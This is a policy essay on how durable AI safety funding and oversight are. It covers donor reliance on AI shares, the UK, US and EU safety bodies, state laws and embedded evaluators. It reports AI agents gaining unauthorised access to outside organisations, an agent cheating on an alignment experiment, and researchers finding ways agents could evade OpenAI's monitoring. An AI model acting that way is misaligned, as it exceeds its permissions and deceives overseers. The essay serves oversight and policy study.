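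Staff face a smaller version of the same choice. In *Ariels Shortform*, posted in November 2026, LessWrong user Ariel_ argued that people who work on AI safety should keep at most 10% to 20% of their wealth in AI, because some of them might have to recommend a coordinated pause on AI development, which could reduce the value of their shares. Another user, who had worked at Canada's energy regulator, which restricts its employees' investments in oil and gas, had avoided AI shares since 2022 for similar reasons, probably at a large cost. The argument applies more strongly to donors, who have far more at stake and choose which critics of AI companies to fund. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Anthropic's executives favour it, and it funds groups that evaluate both Anthropic and its rivals.

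Reserves are the simplest protection for a grantee. If a group with a year's costs in the bank loses 60% of its income, it can carry on for 20 months without cutting anything. A reserve of three months' costs would have carried a grantee through the Open Philanthropy pause, but not through the tougher standard that followed. Building a year's reserve for the whole field would take roughly a year's funding, which is a lot to leave idle if the next few years are the most dangerous period for AI.

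Saving is sound advice for most windfalls, but FTX is an odd case to draw that lesson from. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) suggested that things could have gone quite differently if donors had put much of FTX's money aside. But money saved inside FTX would have disappeared with it, and FTX's creditors could have gone after money saved by a charity.

An endowment lasts longer than a reserve because a group can live on the returns indefinitely, but it is very expensive. At a safe withdrawal rate of 4% a year, each dollar of annual spending takes $25 of capital, so matching the 2025 grants every year would take about $14 billion. That is unaffordable today but less than the backlog in Chuzeville's model. An endowed institute can also carry on for decades after its work has stopped being useful, and donors can do little about it.

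Multi-year grants are cheaper, and they let a group offer proper jobs. But donors lose the freedom to move the money when a better project appears, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes as fast as AI. The protection also depends on the donor's ability to pay. Someone who promises five years of funding while holding only AI shares may be unable to pay in year three. Donors can reduce this risk by paying up front, or by putting the money for later years into cash or bonds on the day they make the promise.

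Berger, by contrast, told Asterisk that donors who have cash today should probably spend it faster, because the best opportunities may be gone once the new money arrives, and someone has to build the organisations that will use it. This is a good way to prepare if the money comes, but if it doesn't, the field will have grown in reliance on promised funding, as it did with FTX.

Having more donors would reduce the harm if one of them changed its mind. In 2025 Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the year before. Reich, usually a critic of big philanthropy, thinks new donors should give through organisations like Coefficient, because these donors want to be effective and spend quickly without hiring a large staff. That would get the money out sooner but give one group of grantmakers control over even more of it. Berger expects well under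 half of the new donors to defer to existing organisations, so the field may get a wider range of judgement anyway.

New donors offer much less protection against a crash if their wealth all comes from the same two companies. Fifty Anthropic employees might support fifty different projects, including some that Coefficient would never fund, and still all have to cut back in the same month.

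## AI safety institutes and laws, 2023 to 2026

A government institute can lose its budget after an election, but not because AI shares fall. Britain, the United States and the European Union each created a public body after ChatGPT's release to address risks from advanced AI. The British one has kept most of its funding and is about to get more. The American one has changed its name twice and has no permanent leader. The EU's has by far the strongest legal powers, which it gained only in August 2026. Three American states have also passed safety laws, mostly before a series of hacking incidents in the summer of 2026 made AI safety politically urgent again.

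### The British institute

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute does research and tests powerful models, often before companies release them. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on national security and crime, leaving out subjects such as bias. The institute, which by then had roughly 100 technical staff, continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

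The science department, DSIT, planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The institute did not exist before ChatGPT, so the baseline is zero and the planned spending would have given a retention ratio of 0.91. After adjusting for 3% annual inflation, the ratio would have fallen to 0.81 by 2029–30.

That slow decline may not happen now. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spreads this evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, about 50% more than in 2025–26.

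The institute has weak legal protection. It is a directorate of the science department, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so a minister could merge or close it without asking Parliament. It also has no power to make a company hand over a model. Even so, it has survived two political changes so far, a change of ruling party in 2024 and a later change of prime minister.

### The American centre

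The US AI Safety Institute began in late 2023 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, shortly after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. The institute was absent from an international AI summit in Paris the next month, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

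In June 2025 the Commerce Department chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead of the one in that headline. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the department wanted the centre to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety. In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department. That is presumably why CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

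The centre still evaluates models for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments as a duty. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest before Fukushima.

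For fiscal 2026 Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for the standards institute's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. Even the full $10 million would be about one-eighth of the British institute's budget and less than a third of Coefficient's November 2025 grant to Redwood Research.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. One lost the job in April 2026 within days of starting, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that officials had understood his appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the head of the standards institute was still filling in as director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

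Coefficient's Alexander Berger told Smith that government institutes in several countries have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". Berger didn't give figures, and Coefficient funds groups that compete with the institutes for staff. But the claim is plausible, because AI companies can pay far more than governments can. Berger also thinks people trained at donor-funded groups could later work for regulators, which would ease the shortage.

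By August the centre had stopped publishing its safety assessments, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House health security office was also close to the president, but it lost its staff within months of a president losing interest.

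Congress could give the centre firmer support. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

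### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in early 2024 to carry out the AI Act, a law regulating AI across the EU. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on other things, such as promoting the use of AI. The Commission funds the office from its own budget.

The office spent its first two years mostly preparing to apply the law, including overseeing a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Its job changed on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

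The companies' duties are set out in the Act, so they would remain even if the office closed. To remove them, the Commission would have to propose a change, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to it. But the Commission can decide how many people to assign to enforcement and how hard to press a company, so enforcement is easier to weaken than the duties themselves.

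### Why political interest fell in 2024 and 2025

In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit. France called its successor in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* uses the two meetings to show how far interest had dropped. Between the two summits, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors.

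*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) gives several reasons for the setbacks. SB 1047 united opponents from universities and smaller AI companies, and most kept opposing it even after concessions. The harms it was meant to prevent had not yet appeared. Companies could foresee the paperwork, but nobody's life would get noticeably better in the near term.

Leicht also blames some of the advocates' choices. In Europe and California they were allied with groups that had other complaints about AI, including an actors' union, which made safety look like part of a broader campaign against the technology. Some advocates relied heavily on the danger of AI helping people make pathogens, then lost credibility when tests suggested the models of the time added little risk. Leicht thinks they should have put more effort into building and protecting government institutes, which cost companies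 almost nothing and so made fewer enemies.

Whittlestone suggests other explanations, including changes of government, more urgent priorities and a growing sense of competition over AI. A change of government explains a lot in the United States but much less in Britain, where the institute kept its budget under a new governing party.

The absence of visible harm can't be the whole explanation either, because Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025, long before the hacking incidents. It mainly required companies to be open about their safety practices, and Anthropic supported it. Its passage fits Leicht's view that advocates had asked for too much. But Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and SB 53 drew on their report, so California might not have passed it without the earlier bill.

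Leicht's case for institutes has held up well in Britain and badly in the United States, where the institute was tied to an executive order that the next president disliked. Few people oppose an institute that imposes no duties, but few have much to lose if it shrinks. Leicht also accepts that waiting for clearer evidence is a poor strategy if dangerous AI arrives suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

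### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations that summer. Nobody appears to have been physically hurt, but AI systems had now harmed outsiders in ways their developers hadn't intended, which made warnings about AI much easier to believe.

Besides the review of the breach itself, OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood test the system it used to monitor its agents. Over three weeks, they found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring a major type of training. METR published the results in October, and OpenAI now monitors all such training for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading models. This was a concrete improvement, though no law required OpenAI to invite the researchers.

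Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the British government's new £120 million for the institute to growing concern after the incidents. The same package has £165 million for protection against biological threats, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect them. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits give the government a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose products the institute tests.

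The American government's main response was a voluntary pact in September, in which Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration hadn't said how it would check compliance. Trump also asked a council of scientific advisers for a report on the risks.

The EU already had a law it could use. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early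 as December.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in a test. But the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test stops being exempt once the agents reach other companies' computers. The developers could answer that they never meant to test there. If the developers are right, the Act may not cover a model when its developer knows least about what it can do.

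The November midterm elections may matter more than any of these responses, but they haven't produced a law yet. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer judged that AI decided few races. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those favouring safety rules did well. It thinks strong legislation is now much more likely, though Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

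### What the state laws require

The clearest new duties in the United States come from three state laws that apply to large developers of the most advanced AI.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
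| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's plan for finding and controlling severe risks from its models. These laws mostly let the company decide what goes into the plan. The audits in Illinois could make the plans harder to ignore, since an outsider will have to examine what the company does. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement two years earlier, so the audit requirement is another proposal that failed once and was ready when politicians became more interested.

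None of these laws began as a response to the July breach. California and New York passed theirs in 2025. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the legislature's regular session normally ends in May, so the bill probably passed before the breach. The incidents may make officials enforce the laws more seriously, but legislators and advocates developed the requirements during the quiet period.

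The state fines are small. New York's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. The state laws probably rely more on publicity and the risk of lawsuits than on fines.

Reporting an incident also doesn't settle who should respond or how. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies and governments would respond together. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each state in advance what they would do in a given emergency. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might file vague plans to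 keep their options open, so Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing or government contracts.

Congress could override the state laws before the audits begin. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a draft by Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would give the American centre a legal basis and set federal rules for advanced models. If a three-year override covered SB 315 and took effect during 2027, it would last until 2030 and remove the first two yearly audits. Strong enough federal rules could make up for losing them.

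### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't block the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

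METR has access similar to a bank examiner's, but less power. A bank can't refuse its examiners entry, and their agency can order it to change. METR is more like an accident investigator because it can only publish what it finds, but unlike an investigator, it needs the company's invitation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) similarly argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. This is an overstatement, since the British institute also tests models. But a company that chooses its assessors can avoid the most critical ones, and an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. The federation's proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and help fund them, making them less dependent on the companies.

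### Would these arrangements last?

The table applies the durability checklist to the British institute, the Illinois law and METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

| | British institute | Illinois's SB 315 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Developers, presumably, for the audits | METR's donors, presumably |
| Who can end it | Ministers | The Illinois legislature or Congress | Either party |
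| Can one official end it without a vote? | Yes | No, but officials could enforce it weakly | Yes, Anthropic's management could |
| Will the money continue if worry fades? | Planned to 2030, but ministers can change it | Yes, while the duty remains | Only if donors stay interested |
| Would an organised group lose something definite? | Mainly staff and researchers it funds | Auditors, once they have the work | Few people outside METR |
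| Are there experts outside it? | Yes | Yes, but few have audited an AI company | Yes |
| Is it useful in an ordinary year? | Yes, for testing new models | Yes, through yearly audits | Yes, through continuing access |
| Must someone decide on permanent money in time? | Yes, before the current plans end | No, if developers pay | Unclear |
| Can someone independent check it and publish? | Yes, Parliament and the state auditor | Depends on who chooses the auditors and what they publish | METR can publish about Anthropic, but nobody has a formal duty to check METR |

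Judged by its text, the Illinois law does best, but nobody has carried out an audit under it yet. The risk of repeal will be highest in the first few years, when developers will already be facing the costs but the audit firms that might defend the law will still be small. Once those firms have regular clients, they will have a commercial reason to oppose repeal, but also a reason to please their clients, just as the Boeing employees who checked planes for the FAA had a reason to please Boeing.

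The British institute has the best record so far. An act of Parliament would prevent a minister from quietly closing it, but wouldn't guarantee its budget or its access to new models.

METR's arrangement gives outsiders the closest view of an AI company's work and is the easiest of the three to end. METR has said in the past that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. This protects its independence but leaves it relying on donors, some of whom own shares in the companies it evaluates. Unlike INPO's members, Anthropic has no insurer that requires it to accept outside inspection, and so far no law requires it to let METR stay. Anthropic would, however, face bad publicity if it asked METR to leave after a critical report.

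## Epidemics recede while AI keeps advancing

Most of the funding surges in this history followed disasters that ended, and people then turned to other problems. AI is still improving, so attention to its risks may not fade the way attention to Ebola did. AI also differs from epidemics in several other ways, not all of them encouraging.

### Shocks that keep coming

AI companies keep releasing more capable models, and each release could renew public concern before the last wave has faded. To illustrate how much this might matter, suppose each shock adds one unit of attention, and attention halves every year. These numbers aren't based on any measurement of attention to AI.

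If attention halves each year and each shock adds 1 unit, yearly shocks bring the level just after a shock, A, to the point where A = A/2 + 1. Attention then peaks at 2 and falls to 1 before the next shock. With six years between shocks, A = A/64 + 1, so attention peaks at about 1.02 and falls to about 0.02. Its lowest point is roughly 60 times higher with yearly shocks.

But people may get used to the shocks. The table shows attention just after each yearly shock, depending on how fast the reaction weakens.

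| Yearly shock | Each adds one unit | Each adds 20% less than the last | Each adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 3rd | 1.75 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| 5th | 1.94 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 10th | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

If each shock gets half the reaction of the one before, attention after the tenth is about as low as after six years without a shock. Shocks could also get bigger, since an AI that hacks a company is more alarming than one that writes essays.

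The hacking incidents of July 2026 came about three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Under the model, attention would have fallen to 8% of its peak by then if nothing had renewed it in between. Political interest dropped, but California and New York still passed AI safety laws in 2025. Either smaller events sustained some attention, or lawmakers don't need much of it to finish a bill they have already started.

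There is good evidence that AI is still advancing. METR tracks this with a "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert, and the AI is usually several times faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

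The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

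METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths of tasks that the same models complete 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's ratios put OpenAI's figure at only about 12 minutes. These gaps are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do months of research unaided. But OpenAI's figure rose between June and October, so even Naam's evidence shows AI advancing, though more slowly.

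Steady progress doesn't guarantee regular shocks, though. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht gives the example that firms might hire slightly fewer people each year without any month bad enough to make headlines.

The contrast with epidemics is also less sharp than it looks, because the danger of another outbreak remains after one ends. More travel and closer contact with wild animals have probably made new pandemics more likely. The main difference is that the public can't see a virus evolving in bats, while anyone can try a new AI model on the day it comes out.

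Epidemics still show that a quiet year is poor evidence of safety. Frequent shocks may open more policy windows for AI, but advocates will need a finished proposal when one opens.

### A flat budget in a growing industry

A public health laboratory whose budget keeps up with inflation can run about as many tests as it did ten years ago, and for many diseases that is enough. An organisation that tests AI models needs its budget to grow faster than inflation, because its work gets harder every year.

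Suppose safety work gets 100 a year and AI development gets 1,000. If safety funding stays level while development funding grows 40% a year, development will get 2,744 a year after three years. Safety spending will have fallen from 10% to 3.6% of development spending, yet its retention ratio will still be 1.

Something similar happened with staff in 2023. The safety field grew, but OpenAI and Anthropic hired so much faster that its size relative to theirs fell by roughly 40%.

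METR's experience shows how a tester can fall behind without losing funding. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks were too easy to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably, so it needed new ones. Each evaluation also takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

Still, safety work may not have to grow as fast as the industry. Testing a model doesn't cost ten times as much when its developer has ten times as many employees, and a good safety method can work for many models. Safety spending as a share of development spending is therefore a warning sign rather than a target. More useful measures would be the share of the most capable models that independent testers examine before release, how long the testers get, and whether their tests are still hard enough.

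Aviation, like AI, has needed more safety work each year as it has grown. It is a better model for funding AI safety than epidemic preparedness, because aviation taxes tend to rise with traffic. A fee based on AI companies' revenue or computing would likewise grow with the industry, though it would also shrink if the industry crashed.

### Money for the hazard itself

ChatGPT attracted money and staff to AI safety, but it attracted far more to the companies building AI. No comparable industry profits from making viruses more capable. Vaccine makers can earn a lot from a pandemic, but they earn it by selling protection against the virus.

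Mengesha argues that AI companies will spend too little on resilience to failures because they are rewarded for speed and market share. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, while the cost falls on whoever has to slow down or pay for emergency capacity.

Even companies that want to cooperate may find it hard. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about which capabilities would be too dangerous to release.

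Sputnik is the closest precedent for this kind of shock, since most of the new money went into catching up with the Soviet Union. NASA's 1965 budget was not a surge in spending on rocket safety. A rival's advance in AI can have the same effect. Leicht describes the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a fairly marginal technical event that set off a self-reinforcing media reaction. Such alarm can easily increase spending on AI itself without adding any for safety.

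On the other hand, the AI industry's wealth also pays for some safety work, through donors who own AI shares. Flu surveillance has no comparable source of money. An industry may decide that it needs safety to survive, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. But most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so a company could share its safety methods without risking the loss of customers, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors.

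The insurer's requirement that all reactor owners accept inspections is the part of the nuclear example most likely to work for AI. A duty that applies to every developer doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage, at least within one country. It does little about foreign rivals, and that rivalry would make an international agreement both valuable and hard to negotiate.

### Harms that nobody connects with AI

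People usually know when they are in an epidemic, even if they argue about where it came from, but they might mistake an AI disaster for something else.

Leicht uses this point against people who expect a "wake-up call", a dramatic event after which politicians will accept their proposals. A cyberattack that was planned with AI and caused power cuts might look like the work of unusually skilled hackers. Officials would deal with the power cuts first and only much later ask how the attackers did it. They might then tighten security at power companies but do nothing about AI models. A pathogen designed with AI's help would be even harder to trace, since investigators still disagree about how COVID-19 began.

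Good safeguards could remove the early warnings. If they stop most casual criminals, the first serious harm from AI may come from a determined group and do a great deal of damage. Leicht also thinks that near misses rarely affect politics, because a test that catches a dangerous model doesn't make national news.

Even a shock that everyone blames on AI could lead to rules that cover only the harm it caused. A deepfake that set off a stock market panic, for example, would probably lead to rules about deepfakes. Leicht thinks the first big shock matters most, because politicians choose their positions then and have laws in place before the next one. He compares those laws to the Maginot Line, which prepared France for the previous war.

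The incidents of July 2026 are mixed evidence for this argument. There were no known injuries, yet *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. So Leicht was too pessimistic about events that do little damage. But those incidents were easy to connect with AI because the agents belonged to companies that had records of the agents' actions. Criminals using a stolen or freely available model wouldn't publish a report. And by December Congress had passed no law in response.

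AI harms are also more varied than outbreaks. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* points out that all pandemic threats involve biological agents, which scientists understand fairly well. AI threats range from terrorists misusing a model to a system escaping its developers' control, and even experts don't fully understand how the models work. Mengesha notes that nuclear regulators have a standard vocabulary for classifying accidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during a crisis. It is less clear how to classify an AI model that copies itself outside the company but can't improve itself.

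Investigators have dealt with hard-to-establish causes before, however. When an airliner flies into a mountain, they can't ask the crew what happened, which is partly why the United States has the NTSB. People investigating AI incidents would likewise need access to companies' records. They would also need to start before anyone had shown that AI was involved, because if they wait for proof, the policy window may close before they finish. Leicht similarly recommends more work on tracing harms to AI, along with alliances with unions and other groups that might lead the debate after an unexpected kind of shock.

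### Research without researchers

The comparison with earlier surges has relied partly on counting people, but AI can now do some of their work. Two safety groups with 20 employees each might differ greatly in output if only one can afford to run hundreds of AI agents.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in training a strong AI model with a weaker one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The experiment's score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it would with perfect training data.

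Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days and scored 0.97. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. A company researcher at $600,000 a year costs roughly $300 an hour.

The comparison favors the agents because they had about seven times as many hours as the humans, assuming the humans worked eight-hour days. The agents' best method also worked well on mathematics problems (0.94) but less well on coding (0.47), and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result.

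Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later tested a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. The researchers had only up to eight hours each, which is very little time for research, but starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

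Both experiments used problems with a clear score. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls this sort of empirical research the most obvious fit for current AI. He says conceptual work, such as deciding what a safe system would be and how to measure it, depends much more on judgement. Anthropic similarly expects that checking results could become a bigger bottleneck than producing ideas. That would make experienced researchers more valuable, but AI might be able to do the work that many current graduates of safety fellowships would have started with.

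AI also speeds up the development of more capable AI. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Anthropic's newer Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The task was to speed up a program that trains AI models, which is useful to any AI developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, though people still choose what to work on.

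METR also looked at Anthropic as a whole. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration in benchmark progress but found no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

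If AI doubles the output of both safety researchers and developers, safety is no closer to catching up. It would fall further behind if AI agents were better at development, which often has clearer measures of success. Headcounts can't show which is happening. Tracking spending on computing for safety research would help, as would counting the results that other researchers have confirmed.

Productivity rises in epidemic work too, since faster gene sequencing lets a laboratory track more outbreaks with the same staff. But AI agents are even easier to cut than NASA's construction projects were. Safety groups can stop paying for them overnight, so a field that relies on them could shrink very fast. It could also recover quickly if the money came back, provided it had kept the people who know which questions to ask and can tell when an agent is cheating.

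### The chance to learn from a first disaster

The panic-and-neglect cycle is wasteful, but it gives people repeated chances to improve. Taiwan handled SARS badly, then handled COVID-19 much better. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody would get to apply the lessons.

Mengesha argues that learning by doing may be undesirable or infeasible for advanced AI, because the harm could be more severe and the time to respond shorter. Nuclear and health agencies built their ability to coordinate over decades, often after accidents, but AI agencies may need that ability before the first serious accident.

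Other people expect recoverable accidents to come first. Less capable systems make clumsier mistakes and have fewer ways to resist correction, so they should cause smaller accidents before anyone builds a system that could cause an irreversible one. The incidents of 2026 fit this view, because companies stopped the agents and OpenAI then improved its monitoring. Mengesha notes that many researchers also think recoverable accidents will be necessary before politicians accept costly rules.

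The main problem with relying on small accidents is that they may stop before the danger is over. Safeguards might prevent the minor ones, as Leicht suggests, and a capable system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Learning from accidents is also risky because one of them might be unrecoverable. For illustration, if each serious accident had a 10% chance of being unrecoverable, the chance of getting through five would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%.

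Governments may learn too slowly even from accidents they survive, because a law written in response to one could be out of date before it takes effect. The Federal Aviation Act passed almost 26 months after the accident that prompted it. In that time, an AI time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about 150-fold. If Naam is right that progress on real work is slower, and the horizon doubled only once a year, it would still grow more than fourfold.

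Severe pandemics raise some of the same problems, and preparing for them has always meant planning for events that nobody wants to learn from directly. Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends several practices for AI emergencies from the law that set up the White House pandemic office, including drills, clear responsibilities for each agency and quick access to the president. The practices seem worth copying, but an AI emergency office would need the dedicated budget that the pandemic office never got.

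Aviation's habit of studying near misses may be even more useful, since it lets people learn before a disaster happens. But it works only if someone is required to act on the data, and the FAA didn't act on it before the 2025 collision near Washington.
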